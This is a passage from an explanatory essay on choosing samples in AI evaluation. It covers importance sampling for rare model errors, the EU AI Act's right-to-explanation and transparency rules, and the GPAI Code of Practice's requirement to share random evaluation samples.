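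Importance sampling can estimate a rate from a sample made up mainly of suspicious cases. It gives those cases a higher chance of selection and counts each one for correspondingly less in the estimate. A state ten times as likely to be selected as under plain random sampling counts for a tenth. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this method to measure very rare errors in language models on simple maths problems, and found failure rates as low as 0.0254% for one type of problem. But the method needs every relevant state to have a known chance of selection above zero. A rule that always takes the top five gives every other state a chance of zero, and reweighting can't correct for states that could never be selected.

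### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand that the deployer, the organisation using the system, provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

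This right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that the rules classifying the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

A second duty requires developers to inform deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, and the instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain it. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I.

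Neither article addresses how to choose examples. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, recommends "illustrative examples" in the instructions where appropriate, but gives no rule for choosing them. Bob's answer to Alice might still break the law, because gender was arguably a main element of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't require him to disclose the other explanations he considered, so she would have trouble finding out.

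The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closer. Its safety chapter applies to models that could pose systemic risks. Developers who sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. They must also include any runs that materially help to explain a risk. Signing is voluntary, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways.

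Combining random samples with especially informative ones is sensible, but five is very few. If none shows a fault, the exact 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 45%. The measure also doesn't specify who draws the samples or require the developer to record the seed, so the AI Office's power to request additional samples may matter more than the first five.
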